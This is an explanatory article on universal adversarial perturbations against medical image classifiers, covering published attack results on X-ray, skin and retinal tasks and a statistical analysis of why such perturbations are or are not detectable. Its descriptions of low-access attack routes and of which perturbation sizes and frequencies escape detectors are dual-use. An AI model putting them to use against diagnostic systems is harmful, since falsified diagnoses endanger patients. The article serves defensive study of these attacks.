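# Detecting universal adversarial perturbations in medical images

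## What is a universal adversarial perturbation, and what can it do to medical image classifiers?

A medical image classifier is a program, now almost always a deep neural network, that takes an image such as a chest X-ray and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. The classes might be pneumonia and no pneumonia, or seven kinds of skin lesion. A well-documented weakness of these networks is that very small, carefully chosen changes to an image's pixels can make them return a different class, even though the image looks the same to a person. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the change is called an adversarial perturbation.

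Attackers usually compute a separate change for each image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates how changing each pixel would affect the network's error, then moves every pixel one small step in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps, keeping the total change within a size limit after each one. Both methods produce an input-specific perturbation, so the attacker needs a patient's X-ray to compute the perturbation for it.

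A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed pattern that works on most images. The attacker computes it once and from then on adds the same numbers to whatever image comes along. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the idea and gave the definition that nearly everyone has used since. Write $k(x)$ for the class the network assigns to image $x$, and $\mu$ for the distribution from which the images come. A pattern $v$ is universal if it satisfies two conditions:

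$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(k(x+v) \neq k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The first condition keeps the pattern small, as measured by the norm $\|v\|_p$. Two versions of the norm are common. With $p=2$, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixels, so it measures the pattern's overall strength. With $p=\infty$, it is the largest change at any single pixel. The second condition requires the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes when the pattern is added, to be at least $1-\delta$. The fooling rate does not depend on which prediction is correct, so it also counts images that the network classifies correctly only with the pattern.

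Some writers use the term more broadly. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) notes that a universal perturbation can also be a patch, a small area of the image that the attacker overwrites. A patch can be obvious where it appears, so detecting one is a different problem from detecting the patterns discussed here, which are small at every pixel.

### How one pattern can work on many images

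The search starts with a blank pattern and goes through a collection of sample images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes an image's predicted class, the search moves on to the next image. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that would push the image over the network's decision boundary (the surface in image space where the predicted class switches), adds that change to the pattern, and shrinks the result back to the allowed size. Over several passes, the pattern accumulates changes computed for many images, and the search stops once the fooling rate is high enough.

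This works on photographs, although the changes could have cancelled each other out. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six networks on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and allowed a maximum change of 10 grey levels out of 255 at any pixel. The networks changed their answers between 78% and 94% of the time on 50,000 photographs not used in the search. With the other norm, the limit was 2,000, about 4% of the norm of an average photograph. A pattern of that size had a fooling rate of 85% on one network, compared with 10% for random patterns of the same size.

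Their explanation is geometric. For each image, they took the direction of the shortest path to the decision boundary and made these directions the columns of a matrix. The singular values of that matrix, which show how many independent directions it contains, fell off quickly. They would have fallen off slowly if the boundaries near different images were unrelated. Most of the directions lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels, so a step that takes one image over the boundary has a good chance of taking others over too. As a check, they drew a random pattern from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors. It changed the predicted class of nearly 38% of new images, well short of the optimized pattern but almost four times the rate for a random pattern drawn from the whole space.

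The same network can have more than one universal pattern. Shuffling the sample images gave five different patterns that were nearly orthogonal, with no two having a normalized inner product above 0.1. So a defender can't just keep a copy of one pattern and look for it.

A universal perturbation is harder to make than an input-specific one but easier to use. It is harder to make because it must generalize over many images and models, according to *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which offers a better search method. It is easier to use because the attacker needs no access to the input, whereas an input-specific attack requires knowledge of the exact input (*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, 2025). Most research in medical imaging has nonetheless studied input-specific attacks. *Auto encoder-based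 defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* cites a survey of the medical literature in which gradient-based methods such as FGSM and PGD are the most frequently used. This is why so much of the evidence on detection concerns these methods.

Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, tested input-specific and universal perturbations on a network that classifies patches of stained breast tissue by whether they contain tumour cells. Their input-specific PGD attacks succeeded on every image, even when no pixel could change by more than half a grey level. Their universal pattern, computed only from tumour patches, made the network miss the tumour in 319 of 376 test patches (84.8%). They also showed a pathologist two copies each of 20 tumour patches, along with attacked versions (apparently input-specific). The pathologist recognized the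 tumour in 17 and 18 of the 20 originals in the two sets, and in 18 of the 20 attacked versions in each set. The test was tiny and had only one reader, but it gives no reason to hope that a human reviewer would notice the attack.

### The attack on three diagnostic tasks

The main study of universal perturbations in medical imaging is *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021). It covers three tasks: sorting photographs of skin lesions into seven classes, sorting optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of the retina into four, and separating chest X-rays with pneumonia from those without. For each task, the researchers took seven network architectures pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on the medical images. The average test accuracy was 87.3% for skin lesions, 95.8% for OCT scans and 98.4% for chest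 X-rays.

They set the size of each pattern as a percentage of the average norm of an image in the same dataset. The average chest X-ray had a norm of 40,738. Four per cent of that is about 1,630, which is a root-mean-square change of about 5.4 grey levels out of 255 when spread over 299 × 299 pixels. This counts the X-ray as a single grey channel. If the software had stored it as three identical colour channels, the figure would be nearer 3. Percentages don't compare well across tasks, because OCT scans are mostly dark and a 6% pattern on one is weaker in grey levels than a 4% pattern on an X-ray.

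The table gives the results for Inception V3, the architecture they studied most closely, on test images using the $p=2$ norm. The grey levels are converted as just described, with three colour channels for the skin photographs. The random pattern is a control of the same size.

| Task | Pattern size | Grey levels (root-mean-square) | Fooling rate | Random pattern | Fooling rate after retraining |
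|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 4% | 6.6 | 92.2% | 14.1% | 82.1% |
| Retinal OCT | 6% | 3.0 | 70.2% | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 4% | 5.4 | 81.7% | 2.4% | 46.7% |

On chest X-rays, a random pattern changes one in forty of the classifier's answers, while an optimized pattern of the same strength changes four in five. The damage comes from how the pattern is arranged, so a detector that reacts only to the amount of added noise would be measuring the wrong property. The other six architectures gave broadly similar results, with fooling rates from 88% to 95% on skin lesions and from 50% to 73% on OCT scans.

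The errors fall mostly into a few classes. Inception V3 assigned most of the attacked skin photographs to actinic keratosis and dermatofibroma, and most of the attacked OCT scans to choroidal neovascularization, a growth of abnormal blood vessels under the retina. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had seen the same pattern in everyday photographs and called such classes dominant labels. Hirano and colleagues suggest that this happens with skin lesions because the search favors perturbations that change many answers, and assigning every image to a rare class changes almost all of them. Only 76 of their 7,000 training photographs showed a dermatofibroma. The dominant class can also differ between models, as VGG16 assigned most of the attacked skin lesions to benign keratosis.

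The chest X-ray dataset has two balanced classes. A pattern that drives every X-ray into one class therefore has a fooling rate of only about 50%, since half of them were already in that class. This happened with VGG16 and VGG19. The 81.7% fooling rate for Inception V3 means that a single fixed pattern made the model classify most pneumonia X-rays as normal and most normal X-rays as pneumonia. Anyone who watched the results for a day would notice if every X-ray got the same diagnosis. Swapped diagnoses would be harder to notice, because the proportion of pneumonia diagnoses would stay roughly the same, at least when the two classes are equally common.

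The attacks described so far are nontargeted, meaning that the attacker wants any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class, and success is measured by the share of images classified as that class. This share has a baseline above zero because some images belong to the class anyway. With patterns of just 2%, Inception V3 classified 96.1% of chest X-rays as "normal" and 93.3% as "pneumonia" when those were the respective targets, compared with about half for random patterns. For skin lesions, 94.4% were classified as melanoma, compared with 12.2% for random patterns. The attack was least effective when the target was the healthy class in OCT scans, where four of the seven architectures classified only 32% to 42% of images as healthy, against a baseline of about 25%.

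Chest X-ray classifiers can be even more fragile. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, attacked COVID-Net, an open-source network that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. With a perturbation limited to 2% of the average image norm (for $p=\infty$, a change of at most about 4.7 grey levels per pixel), the fooling rate was above 85%, and the network classified almost every X-ray as COVID-19. They suspect, but did not test, that X-rays are vulnerable because they look much more alike than photographs do, which puts many of them close to a decision boundary. If they are right, the same uniformity might make an added pattern easier to detect in X-rays than in photographs, so detection results for one may not hold for the other.

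The last column of the table shows the results of adversarial retraining, which Hirano and colleagues used to try to make the networks less vulnerable. In this method, the defender computes universal patterns against the network (ten in this case), adds them to half of the training images, trains the network a little further on the mixture, and repeats. Hirano and colleagues always tested the retrained network with a new pattern computed against it. After five rounds, the fooling rate had fallen sharply on OCT scans but had barely changed on skin lesions. On chest X-rays it fell to 46.7%, but this was not clear progress because the network now classified most attacked images as normal.

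Retraining worked much better against targeted attacks, reducing the success rate of patterns aimed at "pneumonia" from about 95% to the baseline of about 50%. Summaries of the study tend to omit this result. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*, a survey, reports that retraining largely failed, which is fair for nontargeted patterns but not for targeted ones. Retraining also worked well on COVID-Net, where the nontargeted fooling rate fell from 87.4% to 22.1%, although the retrained network still misread 45% of the attacked images of other pneumonias. Retraining therefore helps in some tasks and against some attacks, but nobody has shown how to predict which.

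### Who could make such a pattern

The attacker in these experiments has the network's weights and its training images. That is realistic for an open-source model like COVID-Net but much less so for a commercial product. In two further studies, the same laboratory tested how much of this access an attacker can do without.

*Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (Koga and Takemoto, 2021) describes an attack that uses only the classifier's confidence scores, without access to its weights. The search makes a small random change to the pattern, keeps it if the classifier's confidence in its original answers drops over the whole set of images, and discards it otherwise. It used 1,000 skin photographs, 800 OCT scans or 200 chest X-rays, none of them from the training data. With $p=2$, the fooling rate on skin lesions was 72% to 79%, not far below the rate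 with full access. On chest X-rays it reached only 42% to 52%, with most images classified as pneumonia. On OCT scans it ranged from 5.5% to 75.1%, depending on the architecture and the norm, even though the patterns were larger, at 8%.

Targeted attacks were better at making healthy patients appear ill than at hiding disease. They caused 92% to 98% of chest X-rays to be classified as pneumonia. Attacks meant to get X-rays classified as normal clearly succeeded on only one of three architectures, and those meant to do the same for OCT scans did no better than random patterns.

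The method also needs many queries. For the chest X-rays, it runs for up to 5,000 rounds and tests as many as two trial patterns per round on 200 images, which comes to about two million requests. Koga and Takemoto reply that this hardly matters, because the attacker makes the pattern once and can then keep using it. That is true if the attacker has a private copy of the product, but less so if the requests go to a server whose owner reads the logs. The method also needs the scores for all classes, so a product that returns only the predicted class would be harder to attack.

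In the other study, *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) computed patterns from 100,000 ordinary photographs instead of medical images. They reasoned that a network pretrained on ImageNet changes little during fine-tuning, and so might still respond to photographs much as it responds to X-rays. When they added the patterns to medical images, the fooling rate on Inception V3 was about 80% for skin lesions and about 50% for chest X-rays at a pattern size of 4%, and 40% to 60% for OCT scans at 8%. Patterns computed from a second photograph collection, Open Images, worked about as well as those from ImageNet.

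When they trained the chest X-ray network from scratch instead, a pattern made from photographs reached only 22%, compared with 46% for one made from medical images and 0.4% for a random one, all at a pattern size of 8%. Pretraining therefore explains part of why patterns from photographs work, but not all of it. On OCT scans, photographs worked as well as medical images even against a network trained from scratch, though with a very large pattern of 16%. Keeping patient data secret is therefore not enough to prevent the attack. An attacker without that data still needs the network's weights, or a good guess at them, and no experiment here tests an attack that uses neither the weights nor medical images.

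An attacker might also build the pattern on their own network and hope it works on the hospital's. In the 2021 study, this mostly failed. Patterns made for Inception V3 had average fooling rates on other architectures of about 45% for skin lesions, 10% for chest X-rays and 2% for OCT scans, whereas a pattern for photographs had reached 53% or more. More recent networks may be more vulnerable. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports one fixed pattern that degrades the performance of several large pathology models it was not computed on. Any attacker must still insert the pattern into the images somewhere between the scanner and the classifier.

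### Noticing the pattern

If retraining can't be relied on, the defender can leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect the attack, though the literature suggests this is difficult. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote in 2016 that universal perturbations are relatively difficult to detect because they are very small. Hirano and colleagues omitted "relatively" and wrote that the patterns are difficult to detect because they "do not significantly affect data distributions". The COVID-Net paper contains the same sentence.

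None of the three papers contains a detection experiment. They measure fooling rates, judge from examples that the patterns are nearly invisible, and state only in passing that they are hard to detect. In their COVID-Net discussion, Hirano and colleagues name some detection methods but set them aside, citing earlier work by Carlini and Wagner, without testing any on universal patterns. The claim that the patterns are hard to detect assumes that a pattern of small norm leaves the distribution of images nearly unchanged, and that a detector then has no signal to use. A high fooling rate supports neither assumption. Either could be false, and the answer may depend on where the detector takes its measurements and how many images it is given.

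A detector scores an image or a group of images and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can wrongly flag a clean image, meaning one with no added adversarial perturbation, or miss an attacked one. The share of clean images it flags is its false-alarm rate. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common, so a detection rate means very little without the false-alarm rate.

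To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image above a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC can hide how many attacks a detector catches when false alarms are rare, which is what a hospital most needs to know. Suppose one detector scores half of the attacked images above every clean image and cannot tell the other half from clean ones. Its AUC is 0.75, and it can catch half of the attacks with no false alarms. Another detector with the same AUC may score attacked images only slightly higher than clean ones on average, and catch almost no attacks until it also flags many clean images.

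Detectors can work on a single input, the classifier's features, or a batch of images. An input-level detector examines only the pixels of one image. For example, it can use principal component analysis to learn the main ways in which clean images vary, then check the part of a new image that this variation doesn't explain. Many input-level detectors are anomaly detectors, which learn what clean images look like and flag departures. A feature-level detector examines the classifier's internal activations or its output. For example, it can use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, to see whether the answer changes. A batch test checks whether a group of images comes from the same distribution as a clean reference set. A standard tool for this is maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two samples. The COVID-Net paper names these methods. Batch tests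 are more attractive against universal perturbations than against input-specific attacks, because every attacked image in the batch carries the same pattern.

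## How much does a small fixed perturbation change the distribution of images?

Adding the same pattern to every image shifts the whole distribution of images without changing its shape. From here on, $\delta$ is the pattern itself (the definition above used $v$ for the pattern and $\delta$ for something else), and $p(x)$ is the probability density of clean images. An attacked image $x$ was the clean image $x-\delta$ before the attack, so the density of attacked images is

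$$p_\delta(x)=p(x-\delta).$$

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The attack adds the same pattern $\delta$ to every clean image, so all the points move a distance $\|\delta\|$ in the same direction. The average image changes by exactly $\delta$, while the covariances between pixels, which describe how images vary around the average, stay the same. This is only approximately true for real image files, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 255 and software cuts off whatever the pattern adds beyond those limits. The cutoff matters most for images with large black areas, such as OCT scans.

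The argument works only because the attacker fixes the pattern before seeing the image. *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples* (2024), a theoretical paper, contrasts this case with an adversary who sees the data first. In its simplest model, someone tosses a biased coin many times, the adversary looks at the results and turns some over, and a detector that knows the bias must decide whether anyone interfered. This adversary can turn over as many heads as tails and leave the total unchanged, but one who must choose the positions in advance will, on average, pull the results towards fifty-fifty. An attacker who tailors the perturbation to each image has the first adversary's freedom, which a universal pattern doesn't allow.

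### What stays nearly the same and what moves

Adding the pattern hardly changes several familiar summaries of an image. Mean brightness stays nearly the same because the pattern lightens some pixels about as much as it darkens others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed a pattern for stained tissue in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*. Its pixel values centre on roughly zero, with spikes at the largest changes allowed. If the pixels of a 299 × 299 pattern went up or down independently by about 5.4 grey levels, mean brightness would typically change by 0.02 grey levels.

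The histogram, which counts the pixels at each grey level, becomes slightly smoother. If the pixel values of an X-ray have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, an unrelated pattern of 5.4 grey levels raises it to 50.3. The image norm changes even less in proportion:

$$\|x+\delta\|^2=\|x\|^2+2\,x^{\mathsf T}\delta+\|\delta\|^2.$$

The middle term is close to zero unless the pattern resembles the image. For the average chest X-ray in the study by Hirano and colleagues, adding an unrelated 4% pattern raises the norm from 40,738 to about 40,771, or by 0.08%.

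The projection of the image onto the pattern behaves quite differently. To compute it, multiply each pixel by the pattern's value at that position, add up the products and divide by the pattern's norm:

$$t(x)=\frac{\delta^{\mathsf T}x}{\|\delta\|}.$$

Adding $\delta$ to any image raises $t$ by exactly $\|\delta\|$, which is about 1,630 for the 4% chest X-ray pattern. Whether that shift is large depends on how much $t$ varies among clean images. If clean images differ little in the direction of $\delta$, the attack moves the whole distribution far enough that it no longer overlaps the clean one.

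### An illustration with independent noise

Some invented but plausible numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose an image has 299 × 299 = 89,401 pixels, and a detector has removed the anatomy perfectly, leaving independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels at each pixel. The attacker adds a pattern too faint to see, with a root-mean-square size of 1 grey level, so the ratio of pattern to noise is $r=0.2$.

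A detector with a copy of the pattern can compute the projection. On clean images the projection varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma=5$, and the attack shifts it by $\|\delta\|=299$. With $d$ for the number of pixels, the separation in standard deviations is

$$\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}=r\sqrt d=0.2\times 299\approx 60.$$

Each pixel alone gives almost no evidence, but all 89,401 together give near certainty, because the pattern's contributions to the sum all have the same sign while the noise partly cancels.

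Without a copy of the pattern, the detector doesn't know which pixels should go up and which should go down. It can still measure the total energy of the noise residual (the sum of the squared pixel values left after filtering), which the attack raises by $r^2$, or 4%. If the detector knows the normal noise level exactly, the energy of clean images fluctuates by only about 0.5%, and the separation is

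$$r^2\sqrt{d/2}=0.04\times 211\approx 8.5.$$

That would still be a nearly perfect detector, but it assumes the noise level is known exactly. This is unrealistic, since a lower X-ray dose or a larger patient gives a noisier image. If noise energy varies between exposures with a standard deviation of 20%, a 4% rise is only 0.2 standard deviations. Two normal distributions of equal width whose means are $k$ standard deviations apart give an AUC of $\Phi(k/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The AUC here is 0.56, barely better than chance. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this detector would catch about 7% of attacks.

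The same variation hardly affects the detector that has a copy of the pattern. Noisier exposures widen the spread of the projection by about a tenth, while the perturbation shifts it by 60 standard deviations. So in this example the perturbation changes the distribution enormously, and it goes unnoticed because the defender doesn't know the pattern and because clean images also vary for reasons unrelated to an attack.

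Whether the change is "significant" depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. Transport distance is the average distance images must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Here it equals $\|\delta\|=299$, less than 1% of the norm of an average chest X-ray. Total variation distance measures how little two distributions overlap, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Here it equals 1 to more than a hundred decimal places. Hirano and colleagues' statement that the patterns don't significantly affect data distributions is reasonable for transport distance but badly wrong for total variation, which determines how well the best possible detector can perform.

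A defender may have a pattern that is only similar to the attacker's. The projection then captures a fraction of the shift equal to the normalized inner product of the two patterns, or their overlap. In the example, an overlap of 0.1, the upper limit among the five patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, would give a separation of 6 standard deviations. The overlap expected between two random patterns, about 0.003, would give 0.2. A poor guess at the pattern can therefore be far better than none, at least when the noise is as well behaved as it is here.

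### Larger patterns are much easier to detect

A pattern of 1 grey level is smaller than most of the patterns in the medical studies. The 4% chest X-ray pattern is about 5.4 grey levels, or 3.1 if it was spread over three colour channels. The table repeats the calculation for all three sizes, again with noise of 5 grey levels, and gives separations in standard deviations.

| Pattern size (grey levels) | Projection onto the known pattern | Energy, noise level known exactly | Energy, noise energy varying by 20% | AUC with 20% variation |
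|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 3.1 | 185 | 81 | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| 5.4 | 323 | 247 | 5.8 | above 0.999 |

Energy grows with the square of the pattern's size, so a pattern 5.4 times as large is 29 times as conspicuous to a detector that measures energy. At 5.4 grey levels the pattern more than doubles the noise energy, and the detector needs no knowledge of the pattern to catch it. At 3.1 grey levels the result is much less comfortable than the AUC suggests, because with a false-alarm rate of 1% the detector would catch only about a third of attacks. (If the pattern differed between the three colour channels, the defender wouldn't need statistics at all, since the channels of a clean greyscale X-ray are identical.)

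These figures depend heavily on the assumed noise. If the noise were 10 grey levels instead of 5, the largest pattern would raise the energy by 29% rather than 117%, and the separation would drop from 5.8 to 1.5. The calculation shows that a small norm isn't enough to make a pattern undetectable, but given this dependence on noise, it can't show that the published chest X-ray pattern is easy to detect.

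### How much noise varies between real scans

The most useful measurements of noise variation come from computed tomography (CT), where hospitals monitor noise to check image quality. These measurements use different units from the grey levels above, so only the percentages can be compared, and they may not hold for ordinary X-rays.

Weaver, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative evaluation of CT global noise calculation methods*, measured noise in 719 clinical exams covering seven scanning protocols. One of their methods takes the standard deviation of pixel values in small windows of soft tissue. Within each of the five abdominal protocols, this figure varied between patients by 11% to 16% of its mean. Energy is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so its relative variation is about twice as large, or 22% to 31%. Another method, which first subtracts neighbouring slices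 to suppress anatomy, gives an energy variation of about 15% to 27% for the same protocols. The 20% in the example is therefore realistic for a single abdominal protocol.

Detection is harder when noise varies more between patients. In the routine chest protocol, noise averaged 14.7 Hounsfield units (the CT scale of density), with a standard deviation of 6.6 and a range of 8.5 to 37.3 between patients, so its energy varies by roughly 90%. Even the pattern of 5.4 grey levels would then stand out by only about 1.3 standard deviations, for an AUC of roughly 0.8. In a protocol for blood clots in the lungs, some exams used a smooth reconstruction filter and others a sharp one, and noise ranged from 9 to 96 units.

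Image noise also varies with the scanner. *CT image quality over time*, a six-year study of six scanners using a test object instead of patients, reports that noise on one scanner ranged from 5.75 to 9.75 units within 20 days. Noise at the higher level has 2.9 times as much energy as at the lower. The pattern of 5.4 grey levels in the example multiplies energy by 2.2, so an energy detector would have reacted more strongly to that scanner's drift than to the attack.

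Reconstruction software has an effect of similar size. *Fully automated image quality evaluation on patient CT* compares three ways of producing images on four scanners. Iterative reconstruction lowered mean noise by 24% to 47% relative to the conventional method, and a deep-learning denoiser lowered it by 50% to 53%. Halving the noise removes three quarters of its energy. In the example, a denoised image with the attacker's 3.1-grey-level pattern added would still have less residual energy than a clean image without denoising.

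A defender can remove part of this variation. Scanners usually record the dose and reconstruction method, so a detector could use a separate threshold for each combination, or predict each exam's noise and measure the difference from that prediction. Only the remaining variation would then hide the attack.

### When neighbouring pixels vary together

Trying to remove the anatomy from real images doesn't leave independent noise, because some anatomy always remains and the noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels. The same reasoning still works if the images follow a multivariate normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how every pixel varies with every other.

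Abbey and Eckstein (2014), in *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, use this model to study how well people find a known shape in noisy textures. Images with and without the shape follow two normal distributions that differ only by a shift, just like attacked and clean images here. The best detector is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ instead of the pattern itself, and it separates the two cases by

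$$d'=\sqrt{\delta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

standard deviations. With independent noise, $\Sigma$ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix and the formula gives $r\sqrt d$ again.

A two-pixel image shows how correlation between neighbouring pixels affects the separation. Suppose both pixels vary with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A pattern that raises both by 1 grey level has a separation of 0.21. A pattern that raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1 has the same norm, but its separation is 0.89, more than four times as large. The separation is larger because neighbouring pixels in clean images rarely differ much in brightness.

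Correlation also makes the plain projection a poor choice for some patterns. *A practical approach to the spatial‐domain calculation of nonprewhitening model observers* gives the formula for a detector that knows the pattern but ignores correlations in the noise:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\delta^{\mathsf T}\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,\delta}}.$$

If the pattern raises only one of the two pixels by 1, this detector achieves a separation of 0.20. The best detector, which uses the unchanged pixel to predict its neighbour's original value, achieves 0.46.

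Images aren't normally distributed either, but for a small enough pattern that turns out not to matter for the form of the test. Goel and Moulin (2020), in *Locally Optimal Detection of Stochastic Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an image is with and without the attack. For a small shift,

$$\ln\frac{p(x-\delta)}{p(x)}\approx-\delta^{\mathsf T}\nabla\ln p(x).$$

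The gradient $\nabla\ln p(x)$ points in the direction that would make the image more probable. The test therefore gives a high score when subtracting a little of the pattern would make the image more probable. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, the score is $\delta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, the same weighted sum as before.

In practice, the true distribution of the inputs, $p$, is usually unknown, as *Fast Locally Optimal Detection of Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) notes. Even a normal approximation cannot be estimated reliably for whole images, because the covariance matrix for 89,401 pixels has nearly four billion distinct entries, and Hirano and colleagues had 1,800 training X-rays. An estimate from so few images would show no variation in most directions, and the formula would then imply infinitely good detection. Goel and Moulin avoid this by cutting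 the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, each with a covariance matrix of only 2,080 distinct entries, and treating the blocks as independent. Their approximation works well on photographs when the detector learns from examples of the patterns.

### Why a smooth pattern hides better than a fine-grained one

The two-pixel example generalizes through spatial frequency, which describes how quickly brightness alternates across an image. Low frequencies make up broad shapes such as the outline of a lung, and high frequencies make up fine grain. If the clean variation has the same statistics everywhere in the image, a Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, turns the Gaussian formula into a sum over frequencies:

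$$d'^2=\sum_f\frac{|\hat\delta(f)|^2}{N(f)}.$$

Here $|\hat\delta(f)|^2$ is the pattern's energy at frequency $f$, and $N(f)$ is the power of the variation in clean images at that frequency. A pattern is hard to detect if its energy is at frequencies where clean images already vary a lot. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* calculates the best weights for CT in this way, but adds a small constant to $N(f)$ to account for the rounding of pixel values. Without it, the weights would diverge at frequencies with no noise.

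Clean images vary most at low frequencies. The power of this variation falls roughly as $1/f^\beta$, and Abbey and Eckstein cite exponents around 2 for natural scenes and 3 or more for projection X-rays of the breast. With an exponent of 3, the power at ten times the frequency is a thousandth as large, so a perturbation with the same energy is about 32 times as easy to detect there. With an exponent of 2, it is 10 times as easy. This suggests that fine-grained perturbations stand out more in X-rays than in photographs, as long as anatomy is the main source of variation.

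At high enough frequencies, quantum noise, the random variation in how many X-ray photons reach each part of the detector, replaces anatomy as the main source of variation in the image. *A virtual imaging study of microcalcification detection performance in digital breast tomosynthesis* cites a mammography study in which quantum noise made up a substantial part of the power above 0.3 cycles per millimetre. Above that frequency, making a perturbation finer makes it little easier to detect. The noise level also depends on the dose, so the variation described above affects a detection method that uses only high frequencies.

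In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) conclude that universal perturbations that fool a network on most ordinary photographs are strictly a high-frequency phenomenon. When they forced the perturbations to be smooth, the fooling rate dropped considerably. Removing the low frequencies reduced it much less. On the VGG19 network, one perturbation without low frequencies had a fooling rate of 90.1%, compared with 94.4% for an unfiltered one.

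Zhang and colleagues explain this by the network's sensitivity to high frequencies. In one test, they combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. People see mainly the first photograph in such a hybrid, but with one choice of filter, VGG19 recognized the second in 20.4% of cases and the first in 0.5%. A fine-grained pattern can therefore dominate the network's classification while a person sees only the original image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detecting a universal perturbation "should not be a challenging task", the opposite of what Hirano and colleagues wrote a month earlier, but neither group tested a detector.

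"Strictly" is probably too strong. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) divides the frequencies into three bands and finds that middle frequencies fool networks much better than low or high ones alone. The best reported result, 91.7%, comes from middle and high frequencies together. Its low-frequency patterns appear mostly as colour artefacts, which would be odd in a greyscale X-ray. Still, both studies find that the smoothest patterns, which would blend best with anatomy, are weak attacks on photographs.

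At the other extreme, a universal pattern can be a single wave. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports high fooling rates for such patterns. A detector that expects a single wave wouldn't need to know which one the attacker chose, because it could check them all. In the example with independent noise, the largest chance peak among some 45,000 frequencies would be about 5 standard deviations, while a wave of 1 grey level would reach 60.

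Input-specific attacks rely less on high frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that perturbations against ordinary networks tend to be high-frequency, but that adversarial training shifts them towards low frequencies. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD attacks on models that process both images and text succeeded 79% of the time with low frequencies and 82% with high frequencies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that produces mostly low-frequency changes because it works through an image-generating network instead of editing pixels directly.

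Medical images may differ from photographs here too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) examined an input-specific attack on networks that outline structures in three-dimensional scans, and found that the low-frequency part of the perturbation caused the errors in every model tested. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that the most vulnerable frequencies depend on the dataset and the training method. None of these studies measured the spectrum of a universal pattern computed for chest X-rays, so it is uncertain whether such patterns are as fine-grained as those for photographs. If adversarial training also pushes universal patterns towards low frequencies, a hospital that retrains its classifier this way could face attacks that are harder to detect.

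## Why do anomaly detectors that examine a single image's pixels miss it?

An anomaly detector learns only from clean images, so it can score how unusual an image is but can't search for the perturbation's specific pattern. A perturbation of a few grey levels often changes that score less than ordinary differences between clean images do.

The claim that these detectors miss universal perturbations is a prediction based on how they work. There appears to be no published test of an input-level anomaly detector on universal perturbations in medical images. The closest work is *AI diagnostics*, but it trains its detector on chest X-rays carrying a universal perturbation as well as on clean images. The available measurements of anomaly detectors use input-specific attacks or benign shifts such as a change of scanner.

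Many of the methods were also designed to find disease, whereas an attack detector has to screen out unsuitable images. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, point out that "anomaly detection" in medical imaging mostly means finding disease by comparison with healthy images. They reserve "out-of-distribution detection" for screening out images that are unsuitable for a given classifier.

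### Checks on brightness, contrast and sharpness

The simplest detectors compute a few summary measures of an image and flag values outside the normal range. They can catch blur, poor contrast and overexposure. Hong and colleagues list these among the causes of a shift, along with different equipment, acquisition protocols and patient groups. A hospital can set the normal range by computing each measure for an archive of clean images and excluding, say, the most extreme 1% of values.

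The earlier calculation showed that a universal pattern barely changes the mean or spread of pixel values, so ordinary differences between patients easily mask the change. Comparing whole histograms doesn't help much, because a histogram discards the positions of the pixels.

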